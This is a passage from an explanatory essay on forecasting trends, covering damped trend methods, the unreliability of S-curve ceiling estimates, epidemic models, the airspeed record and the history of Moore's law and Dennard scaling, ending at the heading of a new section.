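Damping is a good default for a short or erratic record when the forecast reaches only a few steps ahead and nobody knows much about what drives the trend. Armstrong, Green and Graefe reviewed eight papers on such forecasts and found that damping reduced errors by 12% on average and improved accuracy in all but one of them. Damping should be heavier when known causes push against the recent trend. In 20 yearly series of that kind, dropping the trend altogether reduced the median error by 18% one year ahead and by 40% six years ahead.

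They make an exception for a consistent long-term trend with strong and persistent causes. Their example is Moore's law, stated as computer performance doubling about every two years. They write that forecasting a slowdown would not have been conservative without strong evidence that the causes had changed. Damping is also wrong when a new cause, such as a much better product or the end of a tariff, is about to speed up the trend.

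Direct evidence shows that steady series need different treatment. *Generalising about univariate forecasting methods* finds that a method called robust trend forecast a set of telecommunications series best, although damped smoothing beat it on the 1,001 series of the first competition. Most of the telecommunications series had steady trends, and a later reanalysis found that the most accurate smoothing method for them had a constant, undamped trend. *Is there a Golden Rule?* (Fildes and Petropoulos, 2015) finds the damped trend best overall on 998 monthly M3 series but still advises against applying it automatically. On the series where the same methods kept doing well, a more flexible statistical model was about 35% more accurate than some of the simpler methods.

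Forecasters disagree about what to do when a forecast covers a longer period than the historical data. Armstrong, Green and Graefe would damp the trend towards zero or average it with trends from similar series. Gardner finds this too cautious because, when he forecasts how many frequent-flyer miles airline customers will redeem, mergers or rule changes often leave him with little relevant history but strong reasons to expect growth. His objection applies only when the reasons are strong, and a new technology with five good years behind it may not have reasons as strong as his.

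A forecaster who sets *d* too low and never checks it will repeat the same error every year. If a quantity doubles yearly and she always uses 0.9, her one-year forecasts will be 7% too low and her five-year forecasts 60% too low, because each year she starts from the new level and assumes that the slowdown begins now. She can catch this by keeping her old forecasts and checking whether they tend to miss in the same direction. If one-year forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, independently each year, the probability of eight in a row being too low would be 1 in 256. After such a run she should raise *d*, as Gardner and McKenzie's fitting procedure would do automatically.

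But a fitted *d* can reflect only the breaks and slowdowns that have already happened. Fitting *d* to the running total of a turkey's meals would give *d* = 1 on the morning of Christmas Eve. A forecaster who knows of a limit that hasn't yet affected the record has to add it to the forecast.

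## Can the curve itself show where growth will level off?

A damped trend slows by formula, whether or not anything limits the quantity. A forecaster who expects a definite ceiling, such as the number of households that could buy a product, can instead fit an S-curve to the past data and read off the level where it flattens. Forecasters have done this for new products, oil fields, epidemics and populations. The fitted curve usually follows the past closely, but its estimated ceiling is unreliable until growth is near or past the inflection point.

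### The logistic equation

The standard S-curve comes from the nineteenth-century mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst, who called it logistic. A quantity *x* grows at the rate

*r* × *x* × (1 − *x*/*K*)

Here *r* is the growth rate while the quantity is still tiny, and *K* is the ceiling. The bracket is the damping term, the share of the ceiling that remains unfilled. When *x* is 1% of the ceiling, the quantity grows at 99% of its original percentage rate. At half the ceiling it grows at half that rate, and at the ceiling it stops. Solving the equation gives the size at time *t*:

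*x* = *K* ÷ (1 + e<sup>−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)</sup>)

The third parameter, *t*₀, is the date of the inflection point. Three perfect measurements would be enough to calculate all three parameters, but real measurements contain errors.

The table compares two logistic curves that start at 1 and at first double every period with a quantity that has no ceiling.

| Period | No ceiling | Ceiling 1,000 | Ceiling 100 |
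|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 24 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 56 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

After three periods the two S-curves differ by 6%, so measurement errors of a few per cent can hide a tenfold difference between their ceilings.

That assumes the forecaster knows the original growth rate, which she normally has to estimate from the same data. Suppose the true ceiling is 100 and she has the values for periods 0 to 3. A curve with a ceiling of 1,000 that starts at 1.006 and at first grows by a factor of 1.96 per period matches all four values to within 1%. By period 10 it reaches about 457, while the true value is 91. With data up to period 5, the closest curve with a ceiling of 1,000 misses some values by about 5%. She could reject it if her measurements were accurate to 1%, but perhaps not if they were accurate only to 5%. The true curve reaches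 its inflection point later, between periods 6 and 7.

### How well fitted curves find the ceiling

*Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) found the same pattern in simulations. Data from the early and middle parts of a logistic curve were enough to estimate its growth rate and starting size, but left an extremely wide range of possible ceilings.

*Trying to fit a logistic curve* describes a simple test on simulated data with a true ceiling of 1. Each record had 16 points with random errors of about 0.05. When the points stopped at or before the inflection point, the software couldn't find a best fit. When they reached 88% of the ceiling, estimates of the ceiling ranged from 0.83 to 1.70, and when they reached 95%, from 0.90 to 1.18. The test makes fitting early data rather hard, because the errors were as large at the start, where the true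 values were below 0.01, as at the end. More points narrowed the range of the later estimates but didn't make it possible to fit the early data.

Theodore Modis, who by his own count had fitted at least 15,000 S-curves by 2007, is more optimistic. His *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994) gives a rule of thumb based on about 35,000 fits to simulated data. If the record covers at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling has a 90% chance of being within 20% of the true one. The rule applies only to records that reach the inflection point, and it is hard to use because a forecaster who doesn't know the ceiling can't be sure that the record covers half of the curve.

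Estimates of the ceiling tend to be too low. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), Modis warns that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as the data allow, and that noisier data make this worse. He recommends making several fits that weight the points differently and, within reason, keeping the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. He attributes this to bad luck and notes that it was within the expected error, but it was also in the direction of the bias he describes.

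Because of this bias, someone who refits an S-curve every year may conclude every year that growth is about to level off, much as the *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly did for solar power. Alexander's list of misjudged S-curves on Astral Codex Ten also includes one that a Wharton team fitted to AI time horizons in early 2026.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) found that S-curves fitted to time series tend to forecast poorly unless the data run from before the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, to after it. Once that point has passed, estimates can improve quickly. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* refitted a curve to the second wave of SARS in Toronto in 2003, which reached its inflection point about 24 May. Data up to 25 May gave a final total of 223 cases and data up to 29 May gave 271, but every estimate from 2 June onwards was between 248 and 250. *Simple framework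 for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* likewise found that, for the Zika outbreaks in Brazil in 2015 and 2016, estimates of the final size stabilised only when the data reached slightly past the inflection point.

A forecaster also has to decide which quantity has the ceiling. Modis fitted one S-curve to Microsoft's quarterly revenue and another to its total revenue to date. On the first curve, revenue rises to a plateau and stays there, which suits a company that will last. On the second, revenue peaks and then falls, as sales of a single product do. In 2007 Modis favoured the second and thought Microsoft's market might be about half full, which would have put its revenue near its peak. By 2025 the company's yearly revenue was more than five times as high. Modis had made an exception in case Microsoft changed so much that it became in effect a different "species", and its move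 into cloud computing might qualify. But that exception makes it hard to say what result would have proved the forecast wrong.

### Damping that starts late

All these tests assume that growth slows as the logistic equation describes. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* argues that this assumption hides the main difficulty. Logistic damping acts from the start, however weakly, so accurate enough early data would reveal it. In other S-shaped curves, damping can be negligible at first and become strong later, so even very accurate early data may contain no usable trace of it.

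For example, we can replace *x*/*K* in the damping term with (*x*/*K*)⁴. At a tenth of the ceiling, growth then slows by only 0.01% instead of 10%. A quantity that starts at 1 and has a ceiling of 100 reaches 31.9 after five periods, compared with 32 without a ceiling. This curve is closer to pure doubling than the logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 is. The quantity reaches 62 after six periods and 92 after seven, when it has almost no room left to grow, so a forecaster would have had about one period's warning.

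The post gives a reason to expect this with new products. Marketers often distinguish the enthusiasts who buy first from the more cautious majority who follow. If the two groups behave differently, early sales show how quickly enthusiasts buy the product but not how many other people will want it. A survey of people who haven't bought it could be more useful for estimating that number than another year of sales figures.

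### An epidemic in a town of known size

Sometimes a forecaster can learn the ceiling from something other than the curve. A disease that people catch only once can't infect more people in a town than live there, and a simple model gives a more precise limit. The SIR model, set out in *Epidemic prediction and control in clustered populations* (2010), divides people into those who are susceptible, infectious, and recovered or dead. Its main parameter is the reproduction number, the average number of people one case infects when nearly everyone is susceptible.

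Take a town of 100,000 people and a reproduction number of 2.

1. At first, each case infects two others, and the number of cases grows exponentially.
2. Once 50,000 people have caught the disease, half of the contacts that would have spread it are with people who can no longer catch it. Each case now infects only one other, so the number of people infectious at the same time stops rising.
3. The disease doesn't stop there, because about 15,000 people are infectious at this peak and each still infects others, though fewer than one on average.
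4. Let *z* be the share of the town that ever catches the disease. Those people make 2*z* infectious contacts per resident, spread at random, so the chance that a given resident escapes them all is e<sup>−2*z*</sup>. That share must equal 1 − *z*, so *z* = 1 − e<sup>−2*z*</sup>, which gives *z* = 0.80.

About 80,000 people therefore catch the disease in the end. A forecaster who knows the reproduction number can calculate this in the first week, when a curve fitted to the case count could give almost any ceiling. But the calculation assumes that people mix at random and that nothing changes their contacts or their immunity. The next table shows how much the result can change when either assumption is wrong.

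| | Infected by the peak | Infectious at the peak | Ever infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction number 2, nobody immune | 50% | 15% | 80% |
| People cut their contacts by a quarter | 33% | 6% | 58% |
| 30% are immune from the start | 20% | 3% | 36% |

In both of the lower rows, early growth is at most half as fast as in the first row, so the peak also comes later. If people cut their contacts by 40%, the epidemic levels off after infecting 31% of the town. A chart would show a complete S-curve, but 69% of the residents would still be susceptible. If they resumed their usual contacts and somebody reintroduced the disease, each infected person would infect about 1.4 others and a second wave would begin.

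Something similar happened in the United States in 2020. Modis, who wrote the pages on logistic forecasts in the survey *Forecasting* (2020), found that daily COVID-19 infections outside three eastern states rose in two S-shaped steps between March and July, each followed by a plateau. He interprets the plateaus as the number of infections Americans were willing to tolerate. If so, the ceiling depended on public opinion and was far below the limit set by the size of the population.

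Spain's first wave shows how hard it is to forecast a peak when behaviour is changing. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, added confinement to the SIR model and fitted it to Spanish data up to 29 March, about two weeks into the lockdown. The curve was already bending, but the model gave only a 26% chance that the measures would produce a peak. Its 95% range ran from the epidemic flattening to continued exponential growth at a different rate. In their model, confinement bends the curve whether it stops the epidemic or only slows it, so you can't tell from the bend alone which is happening.

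The number of active cases peaked around 18 April. That doesn't refute the 26%, because Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended. Castro and colleagues also fitted the model to error-free simulated data and still got a wide spread of possible paths, so better measurement would not have removed the uncertainty. In that test, however, the model predicted the epidemic's direction much better than its size. It gave a 97% chance that the epidemic would not be brought under control, which was correct.

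### One S-curve after another

Even a correct ceiling may apply to only one way of producing growth. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) fits an S-curve to all the crude oil that American producers have extracted by the traditional method. The data cover 85% of the curve, and the ceiling is estimated to within 2.8% at 95% confidence, a far narrower range than any early fit could give. But the fit leaves out shale oil, which has since raised total American output above its 1970 peak.

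When a new method takes over as the old one levels off, several S-curves can add up to a longer exponential. Suppose each method takes ten years to reach its ceiling, and each ceiling is eight times as high as the last. If every successor is ready on time, the quantity grows eightfold per decade, or doubles every 3.3 years, and its line on a logarithmic scale is straight apart from some ripples. If every successor is five years late, the quantity doubles every five years on average, with long flat stretches. If no successor comes, growth ends at the current ceiling. The forecast therefore depends on whether a successor will arrive in time, which a curve fitted to the present method can't show.

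The biologist Raymond Pearl applied this idea to populations in the early twentieth century. According to *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth*, he and Lowell Reed suggested that a population could move on to a higher ceiling well before it reached the previous one, so no plateau would appear. Their analysis described American growth up to 1930, but later growth was significantly greater. Pearl and others also predicted a succession of ceilings for the world population, which passed every one without pausing, according to *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem*. A forecaster can fit almost any history by adding another S-curve whenever the last one fails, but this doesn't help her predict where the next ceiling will be.

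### The airspeed record

Aircraft went through several such generations. The Wright brothers' plane flew at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, and by April 1939 a German racing plane with a piston engine and a propeller had reached 469. Piston-engined planes were by then almost at their limit. The official speed record for them stood until 1969, when it rose to only 483.

Jets carried the overall record much higher. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds that the record rose by an average of 16 miles an hour each year until 1956, when the Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet, set a record 19 years ahead of the trend. From then until 1965 it rose by 129 miles an hour each year, to 2,070. The series has only one later record, 2,193 miles an hour (3,530 km/h), which an American SR-71 Blackbird set in July 1976 and still holds.

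These steps prolonged growth, but not at a steady exponential rate. The record doubled about every 9 years between 1903 and 1939, and about every 17 years between 1939 and 1976. A forecaster in 1939 who correctly put the limit for piston engines near 500 miles an hour, but took it for the limit of flight, would have guessed too low by a factor of more than four. One in 1965 who projected the previous nine years' progress forward would have expected almost 10,000 miles an hour by 2026, too high by about the same factor.

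Part of the reason for the halt is physical. Air that piles up against the front of a fast plane heats up roughly with the square of the plane's speed. It reaches about 420°C at the Blackbird's record speed and would reach about 1,000°C at one and a half times that speed, far too hot for the titanium that made up most of the aircraft. The Blackbird's engines worked partly as ramjets, which use the plane's own speed to compress the incoming air, and Astral Codex Ten puts the limit of this technology at about 3,500 km/h. Some ramjet missiles have flown faster, so that figure fits the Blackbird better than ramjets in general. The crewed, rocket-powered X-15 also flew faster, reaching about 7,270 km/h in 1967, but it doesn't count towards this record because a bomber had to carry it into the air.

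The other reason was money. A faster plane would have needed new materials and engines, and few customers had a use for one. Satellites could do much of the Blackbird's work of photographing other countries, and the US Air Force retired it for good in 1998. Alexander thinks a smart engineer could have worked out the speed limit, and a smart economist could have predicted that no country would pay to go beyond it. The economist's prediction looks easier now than it would have in 1965, when Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States were all paying for supersonic airliners.

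## Why did some trends in computer chips stop while others went on?

For decades, each generation of computer chips ran faster than the last and held more transistors, the tiny electrical switches that do the computing. Around 2004, chip speeds almost stopped rising, much as aircraft speeds had, but the number of transistors kept growing. People often call both trends Moore's law, after Gordon Moore, a chemist who co-founded the chipmaker Intel.

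### What Moore predicted

Moore (1965), in *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits*, argued that at any given time, some number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and the packaging over more of them, but it also makes a fault more likely. In 1965 the cheapest number was about 50. Moore estimated that it doubled every year and would reach 65,000 in 1975.

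According to the Computer History Museum's *"Moore's Law" Predicts the Future of Integrated Circuits*, Moore had drawn his line through five points from 1959 to 1964, so his ten-year forecast covered about twice as long a period as his data. The number of components on a chip doubled nine times in those ten years instead of ten, so the forecast was too high by a factor of two. In a 2005 interview, Moore called it a "lucky extrapolation".

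Ten years after his first forecast, Moore (1975) split the growth in components per chip since 1959 into three causes in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*. Chips had become about 20 times larger, and finer lines had made room for 32 times as many components in the same area. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "cleverness", meaning that designers had filled space they used to waste. Multiplied together, these factors give the recorded growth of roughly 65,000-fold.

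Moore saw no reason for the first two causes, larger chips and finer lines, to weaken soon. But the latest designs had little waste left to remove, so he thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. He concluded that the number of components per chip would soon double every two years instead of every year. His figures support this, because the first two causes alone had produced a doubling every 1.7 years.

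Moore expected growth to continue at the old rate for about five more years because of a new kind of memory chip. Those chips turned out to be prone to errors, and growth slowed straight away, as Moore (2003) recalled in *Keynote Transcript*. He was right about the cause of the slowdown and close on the new rate, but the slowdown came about five years earlier than he had predicted.

### Four trends under one name

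Many people quote Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months, but Moore never gave that figure. He attributed it to his Intel colleague Dave House, who combined the growing number of transistors with their rising speed to forecast computer performance. At least four trends are called Moore's law, and all of them were fast until about 2000.

- **Transistors per chip.** This number doubled every 1.96 years in Intel's new processors, according to Gelsinger (2001), in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*. Pat Gelsinger was then in charge of chip architecture at Intel.
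- **Cost per transistor.** By Moore's estimate, the average price fell from about a dollar to a fifth of a millionth of a dollar in 35 years, so it halved about every 1.6 years.
- **Clock speed.** This is the number of steps a processor takes per second, measured in gigahertz (GHz), or billions of steps. Gelsinger reports that it rose 50-fold in the 1990s, a doubling every 1.8 years.
- **Computation per dollar.** The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) estimates that processors became about 10,000 times faster between 1980 and 2000 without costing much more. That is a doubling every 1.5 years.

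### Why smaller transistors could run faster

In 1965 Moore noted that smaller circuits could run faster without giving off more heat per unit of area. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out the rules for this, now called Dennard scaling, in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*. Under these rules, if every dimension of a transistor shrinks by a factor of 1.4, so does the voltage that drives it.

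1. The transistor takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on the same chip.
2. Each switches 1.4 times as fast, so the clock can run 1.4 times as fast.
3. The energy of each switch depends on the voltage squared, multiplied by the capacitance, which is the charge needed to raise the voltage by one volt. Capacitance also falls by a factor of 1.4, so the energy falls to 1/1.4³, or about 0.35 of what it was.
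4. Power per unit of area is the number of transistors times the energy per switch times the speed. This comes to 2 × 0.35 × 1.4, or about 1, so the chip gets no hotter.

Dennard and colleagues tested the rules by building transistors with insulating layers 100 and 20 nanometres thick. When they rescaled the smaller device's voltages and currents by a factor of five, its behaviour closely matched that of the larger one.

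Everything depends on the falling voltage. The table shows what happens in each generation if it stays the same.

| Change per generation | Voltage falls | Voltage fixed, clock rises | Voltage fixed, clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Energy per switch | × 0.35 | × 0.71 | × 0.71 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Power per area | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |
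| Power per area after five generations | × 1 | × 32 | × 5.7 |

Even with a fixed clock, then, a chip that used all its transistors as before would get hotter with each generation.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on at a threshold voltage. To lower the supply voltage without losing speed, engineers have to lower the threshold too. But heat gives electrons a spread of energies, and a few always have enough to get through a transistor that is off. Shrinking the transistor doesn't change that spread. The current that leaks through grows about tenfold each time the threshold falls by a tenth of a volt, according to a rule of thumb from the National Research Council.

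The next table applies this rule to a chip with 100 million transistors, each a micrometre wide, and a one-volt supply.

| Threshold (volts) | Power lost to leakage (watts) |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.000001 |
| 0.6 | 0.0001 |
| 0.4 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 |

Thresholds used to be around 0.8 volts, so for years engineers could lower them and ignore the leakage. Leakage became a serious part of a chip's power consumption in the early 2000s, when the smallest features were about 100 nanometres across. Real chips leaked more than the table suggests, because they run hot. Leakage is an example of the late damping described in the previous section. It had been growing exponentially all along, but a curve fitted to clock speeds would not have shown it. Someone who charted leakage could have seen the problem coming, and Moore showed such a chart in 2003.

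*Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, describes another reason the clock trend was fragile. Designers had been doubling clock speeds each generation, faster than Dennard's rules allowed, so power per area grew 30-fold even while voltages fell. They did it by giving the chip less work to do in each step. A step lasted 60 to 90 basic switching delays in the late 1980s but only 12 to 25 by 2004. This source of growth was bound to run out, like the gains Moore attributed to cleverness. Gelsinger attributes to it a factor of about 4 in the 50-fold rise in clock speeds in the 1990s, so without it they would have risen only about 13-fold.

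By then the fastest processors used close to 130 watts, the most that air cooling can handle, according to the Council. Intel's quickest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 GHz in 2004. If clock speeds had kept growing at their earlier rate, which the Council puts at about 100-fold per decade, they would have reached 380 GHz by 2014. Semiconductor Engineering's *A decade at the ceiling* reports that Intel's Core i7-4790K, announced that June, ran at 4.0 GHz, or 4.4 GHz in short bursts.

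### Who saw the limit coming

In the paper that set out the rules for shrinking transistors, Dennard and colleagues reported that the current in a transistor that is nearly off "does not scale as desired". They worried mainly about memory chips, which lose their data if charge leaks away. They also noted that a colder chip would leak less. But to match a fivefold shrink, the chip's temperature would have to fall by the same factor, from about 300 kelvin to 60, or −213°C.

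In 2001, Gelsinger warned an engineering conference that power would stop "business as usual". He said that, unless designs changed, chips would match the heat of a nuclear reactor by about 2010 and that of the sun's surface five years later (The Register, *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips*, 2001). He proposed putting several processors and more memory on each chip, adding circuits for particular tasks, and letting a processor work on a second task while it waits for data. This last change adds about 10% to the circuitry and can increase the work done by 30%.

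Yet the same paper ends by forecasting clock speeds of 20 to 30 GHz for 2010. Gelsinger's remedies would give more computation without a faster clock, so they were no reason to expect such speeds. He presented the forecast as a successor to one that he and colleagues at Intel had made in 1989. The table compares both forecasts with Intel processors of the target years.

| | Forecast made in 1989 for 2000 | Pentium 4 (2000) | Forecast made in 2001 for 2010 | Core i7-980X (2010) |
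|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 50 million | 42 million | 1 billion | 1.17 billion |
| Clock speed | over 0.25 GHz | 1.5 GHz | 20 to 30 GHz | 3.3 GHz |

Both forecasts of transistor numbers were within about a fifth of the actual figure. The first forecast of clock speed was too low by a factor of six, and the second was too high by at least that factor. Intel's engineers may have been more willing to believe that clock speeds would reach 20 GHz because they had underestimated them once. Design & Reuse's *Intel unveils 'building blocks' for 10-GHz processors* reports that Intel's published plans also had its processors reaching 10 to 20 GHz by the end of the decade.

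Gelsinger's third prediction for 2010, over a trillion operations per second, was much more accurate. AMD's Radeon HD 5870, a graphics processor released in 2009, could do 2.7 trillion simple arithmetic operations per second with a clock of just 0.85 GHz, because it had 1,600 small arithmetic units working at once.

### More processors instead of faster ones

The case for putting several processors, or cores, on one chip rests on a rule that Gelsinger credits to Fred Pollack of Intel. The rule is that a processor's speed grows with the square root of its area, so a new design with twice the area is only about 1.4 times as fast. If a designer splits one large core into four, each has a quarter of the area and runs half as fast, but together they can do twice as much work as the large core.

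Smaller cores also save energy. The National Research Council compares the Pentium 4 with Intel's much simpler i486 of 1989, after allowing for improvements in manufacturing. The Pentium 4 was about 6 times as fast but used 23 times as much power, so it used about four times as much energy per instruction. Researchers had argued for chips with several cores since the mid-1990s, but few firms paid attention while single processors were still getting over 50% faster each year.

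The gain is possible only if the work can be divided. Suppose a tenth of a program has to run in sequence. Four small cores then finish the program about 1.5 times as fast as one large core, sixteen finish it 1.6 times as fast, and sixty-four only 1.1 times as fast, because the sequential tenth runs on one very slow core. This constraint is called Amdahl's law, and the computer scientist John Hennessy says it ended the "easy" years of multicore chips (Hennessy (2020)).

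A general-purpose processor uses much of its energy to fetch and organise instructions. A specialised processor is built for one kind of task, so it can skip most of this work, but it is useless for other tasks. Graphics processors suit problems that repeat the same arithmetic on large tables of numbers, such as drawing images and, as it turned out, training neural networks.

Meanwhile, new materials and shapes kept transistors shrinking. A transistor's gate turns it on and off. By the mid-2000s, the insulating layer under the gate was so thin that current leaked through it too. In 2007 Intel replaced this layer with a thicker, hafnium-based one that had the same electrical effect. In 2012 Intel began selling chips with "tri-gate" transistors, whose gate wraps around three sides of the silicon and controls it better. Moore had shown experimental versions of both in his 2003 speech.

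Neither change could restart the growth in clock speeds. A better gate reduces leakage, but at room temperature even a transistor with a perfect gate would leak ten times as much for every 0.06 volts cut from its threshold voltage. To escape this limit, engineers would need a switch that works on a different principle.

### The cost of each doubling

These improvements took more and more work. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020) estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s, so the number needed doubled about every ten years. They calculated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, as many as worked on chips in the early 1970s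 would have needed about 36 years to double chip density at the 2014 level of difficulty.

The industry could pay for this because it was growing. Moore's figures show its revenue rising by about 14% a year over 35 years, roughly twice as fast as the number of researchers in Bloom and colleagues' estimate. Factories also became more expensive. Gelsinger put the cost of a modern one at over $2 billion in 2001, and in 2024 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC planned to spend more than $65 billion on three in Arizona. A steady trend in transistor numbers can therefore require steep increases in research and spending. Anyone who expects the trend to continue is also assuming that customers will keep paying for it.

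### A forecast that became a schedule

Chipmakers rely on other firms for their machines, materials and design software. A supplier will have no buyers for a new machine if it develops it two years early, and may lose its customers if it is two years late. Moore's law solved this problem by giving firms a shared date to work towards. In 2005 Moore said that his observation had become a "self-fulfilling prophecy" because the industry built its roadmaps around it, and every company knew that it would fall behind if it moved more slowly. Mollick (2006) quotes a description of the law as "the only stable ruler" for companies, and finds this odd because Moore had to revise the law after ten years.

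Unlike the chicken's expectations, which have no effect on the farmer, a chipmaker's expectations affect what its rivals and suppliers do. This makes the trend steadier than its technical causes alone would. It also makes the trend's long record weaker evidence about physics, because some of the regularity comes from firms aiming at the same target.

However, Moore noted in 2003 that companies had been taking two years for each generation of technology when the official roadmap allowed three, so they weren't simply following the plan. Planning also couldn't overcome physical limits: Intel had a schedule for reaching 10 to 20 GHz, but its engineers missed it because they couldn't remove the heat.

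Later roadmaps also became harder to check. A roadmap shown in Naffziger (2006) has the industry reaching 8 nanometres in 2018. TSMC started mass-producing "7-nanometre" chips that year, but by then such names no longer described the size of any part of the transistor. Intel's "10-nanometre" chips, planned for 2016, didn't arrive in large numbers until 2019.

### Announcing the end of Moore's law

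Several times, Moore himself expected his law to end. He once thought chipmakers could never print lines much finer than a micrometre, because that is close to the wavelength of visible light. When they switched to ultraviolet light, he moved his limit to a quarter of a micrometre. In 2003 he described factories that printed lines a quarter as wide as the wavelength of the light they used. At a conference in 2007, Gelsinger teased him for predicting the end of Moore's law many years earlier (Moore and Gelsinger (2007)).

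In 2013 Robert Colwell, a former Intel chip architect then at the American defence research agency DARPA, said that the earliest Moore's law might end was 2020, or perhaps 2022, when chips reached 7 or 5 nanometres. He expected cost to end it before physical limits did. The table compares several such forecasts with what happened.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Moore, about 1968: insulating layers thinner than 100 nanometres won't be good enough | About 2 nanometres by 2003 |
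| Moore, 1975: doubling slows to every two years by about 1980 | Slowed at once, to about that rate |
| Gelsinger, 2001: no fundamental obstacle for at least ten years | Correct |
| Moore, 2003: conventional transistors last another 8 to 12 years | Intel began replacing them after 9 |
| Moore, 2003: supply voltages can't go much below 1 volt | Roughly correct |
| National Research Council, 2011: density won't keep growing at its current pace for more than 10 to 15 years | Probably correct, since growth had slowed by the early 2020s |
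| Colwell, 2013: the end comes in 2020 at the earliest | TSMC made 5-nanometre chips in 2020 and 2-nanometre chips in 2025, but with smaller gains each time |

These well-known cases are too few to estimate how often such forecasts fail. But in the worst misses, forecasters mistook a limit on one method for a limit on the whole trend, as with visible light. The better forecasts gave a range of dates, or separated the part of the trend that was ending from the parts that weren't. Moore hardly trusted his own guess about voltage, because he had "been wrong on a lot of these other things".

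Whether Moore's law has ended also depends on which trend people mean by it. In September 2022 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, the leading maker of graphics processors, said the law was dead. Within days Gelsinger, by then the head of Intel, said it was alive. Huang was answering complaints about the price of his new products and meant that chips were no longer getting cheaper. Gelsinger was promoting Intel's manufacturing and meant that the number of transistors would keep growing. Each had a commercial interest in his claim, but both claims could have been true.

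### The four trends in the 2020s

**Transistors per chip** are still increasing, but partly because the meaning of "chip" has changed. Nvidia's main AI processor had 54 billion transistors in 2020, 80 billion in 2022 and 208 billion in 2024. Nvidia gives 336 billion for its 2026 model, Rubin, which implies a doubling about every 2.3 years since 2020. But the 2024 model consists of two joined pieces of silicon with 104 billion transistors each, so the number on a single piece took about four years to double. Manufacturers join pieces because printing machines can expose only about 860 square millimetres at a time, and each piece is already nearly that big. Moore suggested in 1965 that building large systems from smaller, separately packaged parts might be cheaper.

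The fall in **cost per transistor** has slowed more. Hennessy's 2020 slides show it lagging behind the growth in transistor numbers because factories had become so expensive. Milind Shah, an engineer at Google, estimated in 2023 that the cost had stopped falling about a decade earlier, with the 28-nanometre generation. Manufacturers rarely publish their costs, so outside estimates of this trend are less certain than those of the other three.

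**Clock speed** has risen little since the Pentium 4. Intel's fastest desktop processor in early 2024 reached 6.2 GHz in short bursts, 1.6 times the Pentium 4's speed twenty years earlier. Intel's next flagship, released later that year, peaked at 5.7 GHz.

**Computation per dollar** has kept growing exponentially, but more slowly. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI found in 2022 that it doubled every 2.5 years for graphics processors sold between 2006 and 2021. The Council's figures for 1980 to 2000 imply a doubling every 1.5 years. The comparison is rough because the two periods involve different kinds of processor, but the difference is large. Over twenty years, computation per dollar would grow about 10,000-fold at the earlier rate and 256-fold at the later one. AI developers have made further gains by using less precise numbers, which take less circuitry to multiply. Epoch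 AI put the gain at about tenfold for 16-bit numbers on specialised circuits, compared with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Developers can't repeat that gain many times, because a number needs at least one bit.

Some of the physical limits that engineers cite are at least twenty years old. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) lists the difficulty of going below one volt and the leakage through gate insulators less than seven atoms thick. Dennard and colleagues also described a problem with wires. A wire that shrinks in every dimension has more resistance, so signals take as long as before to cross it, while the transistors at either end get faster. Intel addresses this in its newest manufacturing process by moving the power wires to the back of the chip, where they can be thicker. Memory cells have also nearly stopped shrinking. They are the same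 size in the main version of TSMC's 3-nanometre process as in its 5-nanometre one.

### What a known limit could predict

By 2001 an engineer could have used physics to work out which trend would stop. Rising clock speeds depended on falling voltage, and leakage would soon stop voltage from falling, but neither fact prevented anyone from putting more transistors on a chip. The same reasoning gave an approximate date, because engineers could measure how fast leakage was growing. No method based only on the shape or age of the clock-speed curve could have done as well.

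Computers kept improving after clock speeds stopped rising, though even someone who understood the limit on clock speed might not have predicted it. Customers wanted computation, a faster clock was only one way to supply it, and firms had the money and the transistors to try others. The industry had made similar switches before, from mechanical relays to vacuum tubes to transistors. In the 1980s, when chips were again getting too hot, it adopted circuits that draw power only when they switch, which cut power consumption at least tenfold. So before applying a limit to a trend, a forecaster should ask whether it restricts what people are paying for or only one way of providing it.

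Substitution can keep an aggregate trend going after some users have stopped benefiting. Programs whose work can't be split up gained little from extra cores, so for their users the trend largely ended around 2004. In 2011 the National Research Council saw no general way to write parallel programs and warned that growth in computing performance might be over without one. Programmers still have no method that works for every problem. Computation per dollar kept growing partly because graphics, and later neural networks, needed the kind of arithmetic that the new chips did well.

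## How soon can one tell that a trend has broken?

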